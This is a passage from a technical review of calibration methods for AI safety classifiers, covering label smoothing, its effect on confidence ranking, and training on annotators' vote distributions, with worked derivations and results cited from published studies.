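The correction turns a score of 0.941 back into 0.99, and 0.0509 back into 0.001. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) prove in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* that logistic regression with smoothed labels estimates the true probabilities only after this correction. The operator needs to know ε to apply it, and developers don't always publish ε. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so routine in image classification that some papers never mention it.

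Another difficulty is that the inversion is exact only for a guard that has learned the ideal scores, and a real guard's scores can fall outside the ideal range. A score of 0.97 inverts to 1.02 and a score of 0.02 to −0.03, neither of which is a probability. The operator could clip these values to 1 and 0, but a guard that assigns a probability of 0 to something that then happens has an infinite log loss.

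Yamasaki and Tanaka remove the bias by applying the smoothing formula to the model's output as well as to the label before comparing the two. The loss is then lowest at the true probability, so the output needs no correction afterwards. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this version misclassified 7.0% of test images with ε = 0.2, against 7.8% for ordinary smoothing. In simulations, it was less sensitive than plain logistic regression to many of the planted outliers, but with clean data it could need about 30% more examples to reach the same precision. It also removes the limit on the logits, so a guard that can fit every training label would again lower its loss by becoming ever more confident.

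Label relaxation, a different modification that is also in *probly*, inflates the scores of rarely unsafe messages more than ordinary smoothing does. With a setting of 0.1, the loss is zero when the labelled class has a probability of at least 0.9, so the guard is not penalized for any score up to 0.1 on a safe message. If a kind of message is unsafe once in a thousand times, raising its score from 0.001 to 0.1 adds no loss on the 999 safe examples and reduces the loss on the unsafe one. The score that minimizes the average loss is therefore slightly above 0.1, about twice as high as with ordinary smoothing.

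### Why a biased target can still improve calibration

Label smoothing would make confidence less accurate in a safety classifier that could learn the true probabilities from hard labels. The argument for smoothing is that real networks are overconfident, and pulling their predictions towards 0.5 partly cancels the error.

The slope of the loss shows how. As the previous section explained, an "unsafe" label with a hard target of 1 always pushes the logits further apart, however confident the guard already is. With a target of 0.95, the push stops when the difference between the logits reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and beyond that point it reverses. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) expresses the same effect as a penalty. If *z* is the difference between the two logits, the smoothed loss is

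$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\ln(2 + 2\cosh z)$$

The second term does not depend on the label. It is smallest when the logits are equal and grows almost in proportion to their difference once that difference is large.

The invented guard from the previous section correctly classifies all its training examples and 90% of new messages, with the same logit difference for every message. If it trains until the smoothed loss is as low as possible, the results depend on ε as follows.

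| ε | Difference between logits | Confidence | ECE on new messages | Log loss on new messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.10 | grows without limit |
| 0.05 | 3.66 | 0.975 | 0.075 | 0.392 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.346 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.325 |
| 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.362 |

In this example, the best ε is twice the guard's error rate on new messages. Less smoothing leaves the guard overconfident, and more makes it underconfident. The usual 0.1 would be right only for a guard that is wrong 5% of the time. A developer needs labelled messages that the guard has not trained on to choose ε well. Temperature scaling can use the same messages without retraining the guard.

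Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, plotted the internal features of image classifiers and found that smoothing packs each class's training images into a tight cluster. New images spread out from the cluster towards the other classes, so the network's confidence in them varies even though the training targets did not. This is why a small ε can work even for a classifier that makes many errors. One of their networks was wrong on more than a quarter of new images but was still well calibrated with ε = 0.05.

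### A trap for language-model guards

With a language model, the result depends on what counts as a class. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has two verdicts, but it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The smoothing option in standard training libraries treats each token as a class and spreads ε over the whole vocabulary.

The following is a derivation, and no one appears to have measured the effect on a guard. Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ε = 0.1 and a message labelled "unsafe". The target for the token "unsafe" is 0.9 plus a tiny share of the rest. The target for "safe" is 0.1/128,000, or about 0.0000008, the same as for "banana". Almost all of the 10% that smoothing removed from the label therefore goes to irrelevant tokens. To get the guard's score, the operator keeps only the two label tokens and renormalises:

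$$\frac{0.9000008}{0.9000008 + 0.0000008} \approx 0.999999$$

The effective target is above 0.99999, which is practically a hard label. At this target, the two logits differ by 13.96, compared with 2.94 when the smoothing covers only the two verdicts. A developer could turn on smoothing, see the training loss behave as expected, and still have a guard whose confidence is unrestrained in practice.

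Reading the raw probability of the token "unsafe" without renormalising would hide the problem. The score would stop at 0.90 only because the remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens, and that share would be nearly the same for a blatant threat and a borderline joke.

Setting the target to 0.95 for "unsafe", 0.05 for "safe" and zero for every other token fixes this, as does computing the loss on the two renormalised probabilities. The derivation covers only the target, not how training approaches it. A short training run may stop long before the logits are 14 apart, and vocabulary-wide smoothing might still limit the model's confidence indirectly by changing its internal features.

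### Measured gains in calibration

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate. In 2019, Müller and colleagues examined its effect on calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, smoothing with ε = 0.05 reduced a network's ECE from 0.150 to 0.024. With ε = 0.1, ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.035 for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 0.056 to 0.019 for an English-to-German translation model.

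Label smoothing improved the translation model's ECE and its translations, but it also raised the model's log loss, and no rescaling of the logits fully reversed the increase. Log loss rewards a model for being certain when certainty is justified, as it often is about the next word of a sentence, but smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain about every prediction.

Huang and colleagues applied label smoothing to language models. They tuned three open models to follow instructions, using either hard labels or smoothed labels (ε = 0.1), and then tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the ECE on MMLU without and then with smoothing, with a column for each of the three sets of tuning data.

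| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

ECE also fell on both of the other tests, for every model and every set of tuning data, and accuracy never dropped by more than one percentage point. These gains are large. Huang and colleagues spread the smoothing over the whole vocabulary, so smoothing this way can evidently help despite the trap described above. But they trained their models on long replies to all sorts of requests and tested them on the exams afterwards. A guard is usually trained on the same verdict tokens whose probabilities the operator will read, and for those tokens a target smoothed over the whole vocabulary is almost a hard label.

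Smoothing clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but did much less for the 3- and 1-billion-parameter models. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability on one token. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence. However, they prove only a limit on how concentrated the predictions can be. Size alone also doesn't explain the results, because the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had the largest gains, which they attribute to Gemma's cap on its logits. The finding is still relevant to small guards such as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

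Guards must also work in languages that their training data barely covers. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned similar models on data from widely used languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, ordinary tuning raised the models' confidence without making them more accurate, and smoothing prevented much of that rise. On one benchmark, the average ECE across 42 languages was 0.05 to 0.32 with hard labels and 0.03 to 0.05 with smoothing.

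The improvement was smaller on a harder benchmark with up to ten answer options, where smoothing lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.159 to 0.153 with one set of tuning data. Smoothing reduced the damage that tuning did to calibration, but that model was still worse calibrated on both benchmarks than before any tuning.

Wang and colleagues smoothed only the questions a model can already answer, because they had shown that fine-tuning causes overconfidence mainly on those. Their method treats a question as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, and it adjusts the threshold during training. On BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions make it the closest of their tasks to a guard's verdict, the method reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.095 to 0.020 and left accuracy unchanged at 90%. Smoothing every question, or a random selection of the same size, reduced accuracy on the tasks they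 compared.

A guard developer could copy this approach, but Wang and colleagues define their loss over the whole vocabulary. If they took confidence to be the raw probability of the answer token, some of the gain could come from probability moving to irrelevant tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one would remove that part of the gain.

### Why smoothing can put confidence in the wrong order

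All these gains are in calibration. Selective classification depends on the order of the confidences. In theory, smoothing should not change that order, because a higher *p* always gives a higher *q*. Xia and colleagues argue that this holds only where the model has learned the data well, and that smoothing changes the order elsewhere.

Their argument starts from the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. With hard labels, the average slope for a class is the model's probability for that class minus the true probability. Smoothing replaces the true probability, call it *a*, with (1 − ε)*a* + ε/*K*. Subtracting one slope from the other leaves the part due to smoothing:

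$$\varepsilon\left(a - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The model's confidence no longer appears in the expression. For the class the model predicts, *a* is the true chance that the prediction is correct. A positive slope lowers the logit during training, so smoothing lowers it most for predictions that are likely to be right. If two predictions have equal confidence, smoothing reduces confidence more for the one that is more likely to be correct.

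Suppose a two-class safety classifier, trained with label smoothing at ε = 0.1, scores two kinds of message at 0.95 for "unsafe". The first kind is unsafe 95% of the time and the second only 60%. Smoothing adds a gradient that pushes the "unsafe" logit down, with an average size of 0.045 for the first kind and 0.01 for the second. If a prediction is more likely wrong than right, this gradient changes sign and pushes the classifier further towards its mistake.

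Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *MaxSup* by splitting the smoothed loss into two parts, and they call the harmful part "error amplification". The name is a little strong, because the guard still corrects its mistakes, only slightly more slowly. When it gives 0.95 to "unsafe" and the label is "safe", a hard label pushes the score down with a force of 0.95 and a smoothed label with a force of 0.90. When the verdict is correct at the same confidence, smoothing removes the hard label's remaining push of 0.05, so the balance between the two cases changes.

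Xia and colleagues measured the effect on new data by training image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet and varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy over all images, but when they required that no more than 1% of accepted predictions be wrong, the smoothed models could accept almost none. In a separate test on street scenes, a smoothed model mistook part of a pavement for road with extremely high confidence, while a model trained on hard labels made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

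They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of object. The models had not trained on these sketches. The table shows how many of each model's most confident 10% of predictions were wrong. ResNet-50 and ViT-S-16 are two standard designs for image networks.

| Training labels | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT-S-16, photographs | ViT-S-16, sketches |
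|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| ε = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

With ε = 0.1, ResNet-50's errors on accepted sketches nearly tripled, from 6.4% to 17.8%. More sketches also ranked in the model's most confident tenth, 1,666 instead of 1,148. Altogether it accepted 470 wrong predictions, compared with 168 for the model with hard labels. This matches the theory, which predicts the most damage where the model has learned least. For a guard, the equivalent of a sketch might be a new style of attack, and the danger would be that the guard confidently labels it "safe".

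Calibration can improve in the same circumstances. Zhou and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. Its ECE was 0.260 with hard labels and 0.158 with smoothing. Lowering confidence on every prediction brings average confidence closer to the accuracy, even if confidence then ranks the predictions less accurately.

Xia and colleagues' smaller experiments are in one respect more relevant to a guard than ImageNet is, because they involve two classes rather than 1,000. They trained simple networks on two yes-or-no tasks with customer data, from bank marketing and online shopping, and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. In all three, smoothing made confidence less useful for rejecting mistakes. Smoothing hardly changed accuracy on the customer data and improved it on the reviews, but the smoothed review classifier made more errors among its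 most confident predictions than the unsmoothed one did.

These experiments used ε = 0.6, which puts the targets at 0.7 and 0.3. That is six times the usual amount, so a guard developer can't infer from the results what 0.1 would do. The effect was also weaker on the customer data than on images, perhaps because the networks fitted this easier data more evenly, as Xia and colleagues suggest. The test sets contained so few mistakes that a different random start could have changed the curves. Classifying the film reviews is the closest task to a guard's, but the classifier was a small network of an older type, trained from scratch on top of ready-made word vectors. A guard fine-tuned from a large language model could behave differently.

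### Repairs that do not carry over to two classes

Inverting the smoothing formula leaves the scores in the same order, so it can't repair that order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that the same is true of any correction that preserves the order.

Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, which replaces the confidence with a different score. It subtracts the average logit from every logit and then divides the largest by the overall size of the set:

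$$s = \frac{\max_k\,(v_k - \bar{v})}{\left(\sum_j |v_j - \bar{v}|^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}}$$

Here *v* stands for the logits and *v̄* for their average. The exponent *r* is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on held-out data. The method works because, among predictions with the same confidence, the wrong ones tend to have a higher top logit, since smoothing pushed it down less. This difference doesn't show up in ordinary confidence, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The normalised score generally falls as the top logit rises, so it ranks likely mistakes lower. On ImageNet and the street scenes, the method undid most of the harm done by smoothing, and it made little difference to models trained with hard labels.

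With two classes the method breaks down completely, as a short calculation shows. If the logits differ by *d*, subtracting their average leaves *d*/2 and −*d*/2. The score is then

$$s = \frac{d/2}{\left(2\,(d/2)^r\right)^{1/r}} = 2^{-1/r}$$

and *d* has cancelled out. With *r* = 2, every message gets a score of 0.71, whether its logits are 4.0 and 2.6 or 9 and 1. A constant can't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

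Skipping the subtraction would avoid the constant, but the score would then depend on the common level of the two logits. For example, adding 10 to logits of 4.0 and 2.6 lowers the normalised score from 0.84 to 0.74 without changing the probability of "unsafe". In a language-model guard, that common level might help predict errors, as might the logits of the other tokens, but someone would have to test this before an operator could rely on it.

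Reversing the smoothing during training does not solve the problem either. A negative ε would reverse the harmful effect, but it also sets targets above 1 and below 0, which no probability can reach. The loss then has no minimum, and Xia and colleagues could not make training with such targets stable enough for an experiment.

Zhou and colleagues' method, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit, whereas ordinary smoothing penalises the logit of the labelled class. MaxSup therefore restrains wrong predictions as well as correct ones. On ImageNet it raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 74.2% to 76.1%, slightly more than ordinary smoothing did. On the degraded CIFAR-10 images it had a lower ECE than smoothing, 0.145 against 0.158, but a higher log loss. Unlike logit normalisation, MaxSup still has an effect when there are only two classes, because it pulls every score towards 0.5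 whether or not the prediction matches the label. But the pull is as strong as in ordinary smoothing, so with ε = 0.1 the ideal score for a message with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe is again 0.051.

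## What does a classifier gain from learning how its annotators voted?

Annotators' votes can teach a classifier which messages are doubtful, unlike label smoothing, which adds the same doubt to every example. In tests on photographs, sentence pairs and chatbot conversations, classifiers trained on votes matched people's judgements more closely than those trained on majority labels, and their uncertainty followed people's disagreements better. None of these tests used a guard model, though one used safety ratings. Training on votes also changes what a score means, because the classifier learns to estimate the share of people who object to a message rather than the probability that it breaks a policy.

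### Votes as a training target

If four of five annotators call a message unsafe, the training target is 0.8 and the loss is the same log loss as before. Many papers minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the target. For a target *t* and an output *p*, the two differ only by the entropy *H*(*t*), a measure of how evenly the votes are split:

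$$-\,t\ln p-(1-t)\ln(1-p) \;=\; H(t)+\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimizing either loss trains the model in the same way. KL is easier to read because it is zero when the model's output matches the target exactly. With *t* = 0.8, a guard that outputs 0.8 has a log loss of 0.50 and a KL of 0, while one that outputs 0.99 has a log loss of 0.93 and a KL of 0.43.

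KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, whichever order they take in the formula, so swapping them changes the result only when the model cannot match the votes exactly. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, warn against the swap, but their reason, that the swapped version is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one class, is not quite right.

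### How majority voting distorts the target

As the second section explained, training on majority labels pushes a guard's scores towards 0 and 1. How far depends on the size of the panel. Take a kind of message that 70% of all possible annotators would call unsafe. If a developer asks five of them at random and keeps the majority label, the probability that this label is "unsafe" is the chance of three, four or five such votes:

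$$0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

A guard trained on these labels learns 0.837 instead of 0.70. The table gives the same probability for other shares and panels.

| Share of annotators who would say "unsafe" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.846 |
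| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.983 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

An operator who wants to block only messages that at least 80% of people would object to might set the threshold at 0.8. If the guard was trained on the majority vote of five annotators, that threshold blocks any message that more than about 67% would object to. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 doesn't fix this, since it only lowers the score of a message that 70% would object to from 0.84 to 0.80.

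Calibrating a trained model on majority labels can make its confidence match individual votes less well. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset in which one cluster of points had a 70–30 vote split but always got the majority label. Temperature scaling, which rescales all logits by one fitted number, reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the error against individual votes from 6.3% to 9.6%.

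### One random vote has the right average

A developer can train a classifier toward the right probability without using the full split. Suppose that each time the 70% message comes up in training, the developer draws one annotator's vote at random and uses it as a hard label. The loss is −ln *p* with probability 0.7 and −ln(1 − *p*) with probability 0.3, so its average equals the loss for a soft label of 0.7. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this for any number of classes.

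Drawing labels makes the slope of the loss noisy. The slope averages *p* − 0.7, as it should, but varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. The noise is greatest when annotators split evenly on a message and disappears when they all agree.

The equivalence also depends on drawing a new vote for each message on every pass through the data. If the developer draws one vote per message and keeps it, a large network can memorise it like any other hard label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier for 200 passes and varied how long each drawn vote stayed in place. On new images, the log loss against the full vote distribution was 0.50 with a new draw on every pass, 0.55 when votes stayed for 5 passes, 0.61 for 10 and 0.67 for 50. Memorising is less of a risk when there are few parameters to fit. Tao and colleagues fitted a single temperature on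 5,000 images with one vote each, and the resulting calibration error was 1.5%, the same as with about 51 votes per image.

A soft label made from a few votes is noisy too. If a share *s* of all annotators would say "unsafe", the share among *n* randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For *s* = 0.7, the standard error of the vote share is 0.26 with three votes, 0.20 with five, 0.10 with twenty and 0.05 with a hundred. With five votes, about a sixth of such messages will get five "unsafe" votes and look clear-cut, and another sixth will get a "safe" majority. These errors average out over many similar messages, provided that the classifier does not memorise individual labels.

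In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's tests with 5 to 50 votes per image, training on the votes one at a time always gave a lower log loss than training on their average as a fixed soft label. With five votes, the log loss was 0.56 for individual votes and 0.59 for the average. But they ran each setting only five times, and fixed soft labels from 50 votes did worse than those from 25, so chance probably explains some of the differences.

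### Evidence from images and sentence pairs

Joshua Peterson and colleagues ran the best-known early test. In 2019 they published CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They reported that image classifiers trained on the distribution of labels for each photograph were more robust and better calibrated. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh have since repeated the comparison with more controls. They trained a network from scratch on 8,000 of the photographs, tested it on the other 2,000 and averaged the results over ten runs.

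| Training target | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss against votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.857 | 0.070 | 0.728 |
| Smoothed label | 0.859 | 0.060 | 0.626 |
| Full vote distribution | 0.869 | 0.019 | 0.510 |
| One vote, redrawn on every pass | 0.870 | 0.019 | 0.505 |

Training on the votes cut calibration error by almost three quarters, while smoothing barely reduced it. The majority labels came from the same votes, which matters because collecting more votes also corrects wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six new judgements for each of a set of handwritten digits, and the new majority differed from the original label for about 3% of the images. Comparing vote distributions with the original labels would count those corrections as a benefit of soft labels. With the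 new majority as the baseline, the gain in accuracy was modest. On disputed digits, one of their networks was right 70% of the time with majority labels and 74% to 75% with soft ones. They found that the larger benefit was better calibration on difficult images.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on photographs, on politeness ratings and on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 votes each on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the votes by 32% on the photographs, 16% on politeness and 13% on the sentence pairs. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but these figures average 20%. Accuracy rose from 52% to 55% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The politeness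 data had fewer than seven votes per item, so soft labels can help somewhat even without large panels.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) asked whether label smoothing could deliver the same benefit without the annotators' votes. Kohli fine-tuned all 86 million parameters of a language model on 2,179 of the ChaosNLI pairs, with five strengths of smoothing as controls. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how evenly the model spread its probability on a pair and how evenly people split on it.

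| Training target | Accuracy | ECE against majority labels | Calibration error against votes | KL from votes | Correlation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
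| Votes | 0.778 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing brought the probabilities closer to the votes on average, but no amount of it helped the model predict which pairs people would dispute. On the third of pairs with the most disagreement, smoothing with ε = 0.5 came closer to the votes than soft labels did, with a KL of 0.143 against 0.167. But on the third with the least disagreement, its KL was 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 for soft labels, because smoothing had added the same uncertainty to pairs that hardly anyone disputed.

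A model trained and tested on the same people's votes might only have learned their habits. To check, Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 votes and tested against the other 20, and soft labels still did better. The gains may still be larger than a guard developer should expect, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs selected because earlier annotators disagreed on them, and most safety data is probably less contested. Developers may also be able to get part of the gain without retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports that calibration after training recovers most of the match to annotators' votes on cyberbullying.

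### Evidence from hate speech and chatbot safety

The closest test to a guard's task uses DICES-990, which contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, each with about 60 to 70 safety ratings. Kohli trained the same type of small language model on it, without any earlier safety training. The average KL divergence from the votes was 0.323 with majority labels and 0.054 with soft labels from 58 votes. For a conversation that 60% of raters call unsafe, a classifier would get a KL of roughly 0.323 by answering 0.90 and roughly 0.054 by answering 0.75. Soft labels also raised the correlation of uncertainty from 0.44 to 0.77.

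Training on three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in KL, but only 62% of the improvement in the correlation. With ten votes, the shares were 96% and 83%, and with twenty, 97% and 90%. ChaosNLI showed the same pattern. A few votes are therefore enough to bring the probabilities into roughly the right range, but learning which cases divide people takes about twenty. ShieldGemma's developers collected three votes per example and reduced them to a majority, so they could have used soft labels without collecting any more votes.

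These results are preliminary. The dataset is small, and one label won the majority vote in 83.5% of the conversations. Kohli also did not test label smoothing on this dataset, so some of the improvement may come from simply lowering the model's confidence.

Datasets with this many safety votes are rare. *System1-Arena* (2026) lists DICES-990, its smaller companion DICES-350, and 70 comments from a hate-speech collection, each rated by 240 to 815 people. Most other datasets have three to six votes per item. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the Learning With Disagreements competition, in which teams predicted vote distributions for hate speech, misogyny, abuse of chatbots and offensive tweets. Annotators agreed fully on 86% of the chatbot conversations but only 42% of the offensive tweets, which the organisers had selected to provoke disagreement.

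On those tweets, the best system had a log loss of 0.472. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.69, and predicting the exact vote shares would give about 0.34, judging by how often the votes split 4–1 and 3–2. The best system therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between those two scores. But the competition did not compare soft and hard labels on the same model, so its results show how hard the task is, not how much soft labels help.

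In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report a less encouraging result on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels, which give each category's share of the votes. Both classifiers matched the majority label on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, soft labels lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.71 to 0.65.

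No method could have raised accuracy much, although Muhumuza and colleagues take the unchanged accuracy as a failure of soft labels. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain kind of post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among such posts with a 2–1 vote, the majority label would be "hateful" 60% of the time, so even a classifier that knew the true split could match only 60% of the majority labels. The two classifiers matched 60% and 61%. The realistic aim on such posts is to lower the classifier's confidence, and soft labels achieved only a small part of the reduction needed.

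### Measuring calibration when people disagree

ECE can make a classifier look worse for learning the votes correctly. Suppose a classifier always outputs the exact share of annotators who object, and every message in the test set has a 70–30 split towards "unsafe". Its confidence is always 0.70, but its prediction always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.30. To get an ECE of 0, it would have to output 1.00 for every message, as if the annotators were unanimous.

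*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this on ChaosNLI. A predictor that reported the true vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, while an ordinary language model that was wrong on a quarter of the pairs had an ECE of 0.14, and only 0.03 after temperature scaling. Kohli's table shows the same reversal. Training on soft labels gives nearly three times the ECE of training on hard labels when measured against the majority label, but about a third of the calibration error when measured against the votes. The guard audits in the second section used one label per message, so a guard trained on votes could have looked underconfident in them.

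Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted distribution with the annotators' votes on each item. For two classes, their main measure is the absolute difference between the classifier's score and the share of "unsafe" votes. Temperature scaling reduced the average difference only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though ECE fell by almost 80%. It fixed some of the worst predictions but worsened some that were almost exactly right.

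This measure needs many votes per item. With only a few, it rewards exaggerated predictions, because an average absolute difference is smallest at the median, not the mean. If 70% of all annotators would object to a message, the median share of objections across samples of five annotators is 0.8. If 90% would object, the median is 1.0. A classifier that predicted the true shares, 0.7 and 0.9, would therefore score worse than one that predicted 0.8 and 1.0.

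The problem affects current competitions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that the third Learning With Disagreements task replaced log loss with distance measures, partly because earlier work had found that log loss behaves counterintuitively. For irony, where items had about five votes on average, the measure was the sum of absolute differences, and one of the two top-ranked teams trained its system to minimise that sum. Doing so makes sense for winning the competition, but it is a poor way to get calibrated probabilities.

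Squared error does not have this flaw. A guard that correctly outputs 0.7 will still have an average squared error of 0.042 against five-vote labels, because the labels are noisy, but any other output would have a larger average error. Tao and colleagues instead keep ECE but draw one random vote per item as the correct label, repeat this many times and average the results. A guard that outputs the true shares is then calibrated.

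### What a score of 0.6 would mean

A classifier trained on annotators' votes predicts how a specific group of people would answer a specific question. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the DICES-990 question, which lists several kinds of harm and then asks about the chatbot's last reply, "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason?" The 173 raters came from the United States and India. If a classifier trained on this data gives a reply a score of 0.6, it predicts that about 60% of such people would say yes.

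An operator with a written policy usually wants the probability that a message breaks the policy, which can be far from the share of annotators who voted "unsafe". Suppose the policy gives each message one correct label and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time. If half of all messages are unsafe, a vote of three to two for "unsafe" means an 80% probability that the message is unsafe. If only one message in ten is unsafe, the same vote means a 31% probability. A vote of 60 to 40 would make it practically certain in both cases that the message is unsafe, although the share of "unsafe" votes is still 0.6.

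A standard method called Dawid–Skene makes a similar assumption. It estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes, then computes the probability that each label is the one true label. When Kohli applied it to samples of the safety votes, one label had a probability above 0.99 for 92% of the DICES-990 conversations and 98% of those in DICES-350. This near-certainty is appropriate if the disagreement was error, since soft labels would then teach a guard to imitate mistakes, but otherwise Dawid–Skene removes real differences of opinion.

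The choice affects thresholds too. If the classifier predicts vote shares, the homework helper's threshold of 0.1 blocks everything that more than one person in ten would object to. This may be a reasonable rule, but weighing the harm of misses against that of false alarms led to a different one, which was to block anything with more than a 10% chance of violating the policy. To estimate that chance, the operator would need experts to label a sample according to the policy, and could then work out how often each vote share corresponds to a violation.

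### Why people disagree about safety

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement: annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or annotators may have different values. To tell these apart, they trained a small set of readable rules for each of the 123 raters of DICES-350 to imitate that rater's labels. The rules refer to features of the conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject. They then compared each rater's rules with those learned from expert labels.

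They found evidence of all three causes. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely, although the instructions asked only about the reply. A soft label preserves this mistake. If 40% of raters misread the task this way, a guard would learn to give a harmless refusal a score of 0.4. Several of the guards in the second section were more likely to call a safe reply unsafe when the prompt was unsafe. Labels like these may be one reason, though nobody appears to have checked.

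Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Here a soft label accurately records that the rule is unclear. Once someone clarifies the rule, the label is outdated and the developer needs new votes.

The evidence for different values is weaker in this study. Raters of different ages and levels of education had somewhat different rules. For example, graduates objected to what could be taken as medical advice about drinking tea for a cough, while less educated raters did not. But with only 350 conversations, a rule can be based on very few cases, and Oesterling and colleagues note that some of the differing rules were alternative descriptions of cases the groups agreed on.

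Other datasets also suggest that carelessness doesn't fully explain disagreement. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led to their label. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the highlighted words overlapped by at least half, so these people were apparently reacting to many of the same words. With only three votes per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether the disagreement came from culture or personal taste. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found low agreement on image safety too. It collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 prompts with generated images, from a deliberately diverse group, and their agreement score was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

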